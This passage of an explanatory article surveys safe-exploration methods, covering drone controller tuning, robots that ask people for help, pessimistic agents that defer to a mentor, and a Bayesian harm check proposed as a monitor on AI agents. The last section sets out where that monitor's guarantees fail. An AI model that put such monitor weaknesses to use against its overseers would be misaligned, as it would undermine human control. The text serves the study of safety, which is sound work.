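Another approach is to estimate the norm from the data, as *PACSBO* (2024) does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe under its own assumptions. But the data for the estimate have to come from flights, which must already be safe.

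### A crash with the wrong definition of safety

Even a correct error bar doesn't prevent crashes if the score doesn't measure the danger. In their 2016 experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a more sophisticated controller and at first defined safety only by how closely the drone followed its target. The drone followed its target more closely with more aggressive settings, so the program classified them as safe. But these settings also amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

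They then added a second limit, a maximum rotation speed of 0.5 radians per second, with its own Gaussian process. A setting had to satisfy both limits, and the program stopped expanding the safe set before it violated either. In a later test, the drone flew circles at 1 metre per second, and the program used what it had learned at that speed to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second.

### Staying safe during the flight

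SafeOpt reduces a whole flight to a few numbers. A reinforcement learner that changes its actions during the flight must also avoid states from which it can't recover. Suppose the drone is 2 metres from a wall and flying towards it at 4 metres per second. If its learned model predicts that it can brake at 3 to 5 metres per second squared, it needs between 1.6 and 2.7 metres to stop. A cautious program must treat this state as unsafe because the drone may already be unable to stop in time.

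Sui and colleagues describe a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that allows a policy only if it can, with high probability, return from any state it visits. Such a policy doesn't always exist. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need a sufficiently accurate model and uncertainty estimate in advance.

ActSafe, a 2025 method by As and colleagues, learns the model as it goes. It uses optimistic assumptions about uncertain dynamics to look for informative actions, and pessimistic ones to check the safety limits. Its guarantee again depends on well-calibrated error bars and on regularity assumptions about the dynamics. The tests on the ANYmal D robot showed that a policy can fail if it relies too much on a learned model.

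### When one mistake is too many

Some methods allow a few violations so that they can make weaker assumptions. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) drops the requirement that the Gaussian process be well specified and controls the rate of violations instead of ruling them out. This suits tasks where a violation only wastes a trial. But if each flight has a 1% chance of destroying the drone, the chance of losing it within 30 flights is 26%.

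Learning by trial can't solve this problem on its own. Suppose a machine has two identical buttons, one of which destroys it, and pressing a button is the only possible experiment. A program that presses one without outside information will destroy the machine half the time. In SafeOpt, the outside information comes from the safe starting setting and the assumed limits on the function. In the three proposals below, it comes from a person who answers questions, a mentor who can take over, or a prior over theories of the world.

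### Asking a person

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, present KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
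2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs a set of examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. To allow a 15% failure rate, the simplest version sorts the probabilities that the language model gave to the 400 correct options and uses the 60th lowest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, both are above it, so both remain and the robot asks.

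The remaining options then include the right one at least 85% of the time on average, even if the language model's probabilities are badly calibrated, which mostly leads to more questions. For tasks with several steps, the program calibrates on the lowest probability that any correct step received, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues report that the robots needed 10–24% less help than with the baseline methods.

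KnowNo assumes that new tasks come from the same population as the 400 examples and that the person answers correctly. A task in a kitchen with an unfamiliar appliance may not come from that population. The language model doesn't need to have generated the right action, because the fifth option covers everything else.

The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If 20 of 1,000 tasks involve a fire risk, the robot could fail at all 20 and still stay within the 150 failures that a 15% rate allows. A user can ask for a lower failure rate, but this takes more examples. For a rate of 0.1%, conformal prediction needs at least 999. With only 400, the program would have to keep every option, so the robot would ask the person every time and decide nothing itself. That is safe if the person is always available.

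### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter propose a more general form of caution in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent assigns posterior probabilities to a large collection of models of the world. It keeps the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and judges each plan by the worst result any of these models predicts. It can also defer to a mentor, either a person or an older policy known to be safe.

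Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. They predict values of 10, 8 and −100 for a new manoeuvre, and all three predict 5 for the usual one. If the agent considers the most probable models until their total probability reaches at least 90%, it considers only the first two and tries the new manoeuvre. If the threshold is 96%, it must also consider the third, so it stays with the usual manoeuvre.

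Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events with a probability as high as the designer likes. Past data can't refute a model in which an event that has never happened leads to disaster, and an agent that is pessimistic enough takes that model into account. The designer doesn't have to list the possible disasters, which would be impossible in a complex environment.

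Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent can still be useful, because its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's while it defers to the mentor less and less often. But matching the mentor may not be enough if the purpose was to find something better. The proof also doesn't rule out harm that has a precedent, such as a crash if the mentor has crashed a drone before.

Every flight is unprecedented in some detail, so the theorem covers only events up to a chosen level of complexity. Covering more complex events takes more pessimism. The theorem also requires the agent's collection of models to include the true model of the world. A collection large enough to make this plausible is far too large to compute with, and Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when the models are very simple. They offer it as a guide for approximations.

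### Bounding harm with cautious theories

Bengio and colleagues apply a similar idea to a separate safety check in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before an agent acts, the check estimates how likely the action is to cause harm and can block it. The check uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts, because an average over theories could hide a serious risk.

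The difficulty is making sure that the true theory counts as plausible. If the data really come from the true theory, they can mislead a Bayesian about it only to a limited extent. Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory. The proof shows that

$$\Pr\left(\text{its posterior ever falls below }\delta P(i^*)\right)\le\delta$$

This holds because the expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never rises as data arrive. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000, there is at most a 1% chance that its posterior ever falls below 1 in 100,000. A check that keeps every theory above a slightly lower threshold therefore has at least a 99% chance of never discarding the true one. As long as the check keeps the true theory, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

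Using this maximum can make the check very cautious. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 1 in 50,000 predicts a 50% chance that a flight will crash, and all the others predict no risk. The average risk is 1 in 100,000, but the check uses the 50% figure and blocks the flight. More data can remove such a theory only if the theory makes wrong predictions about flights that the check allows.

Nobody knows $P(i^*)$ either, so it has much the same role here as $B$ has in SafeOpt. A cautious designer can choose a very low threshold, but then more theories remain and the check blocks more actions. This may be acceptable if a person can review the blocked actions and a delay does no harm. If the true theory isn't in the collection, its prior is 0 and the bound doesn't apply. Fiedler and colleagues' test with $B=2.5$ is a small example of this. The assumed limit excluded the true function, and up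 to 13% of runs violated the floor.

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the check also needs a definition of harm, and the 2016 crash shows how a reasonable-looking definition can fail. And nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for theories complex enough to describe the real world. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed training a system called Scientist AI to approximate it. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could act as a safety check on other AI systems. The mathematical bound would still hold only if the approximation doesn't underrate the theories that predict harm.
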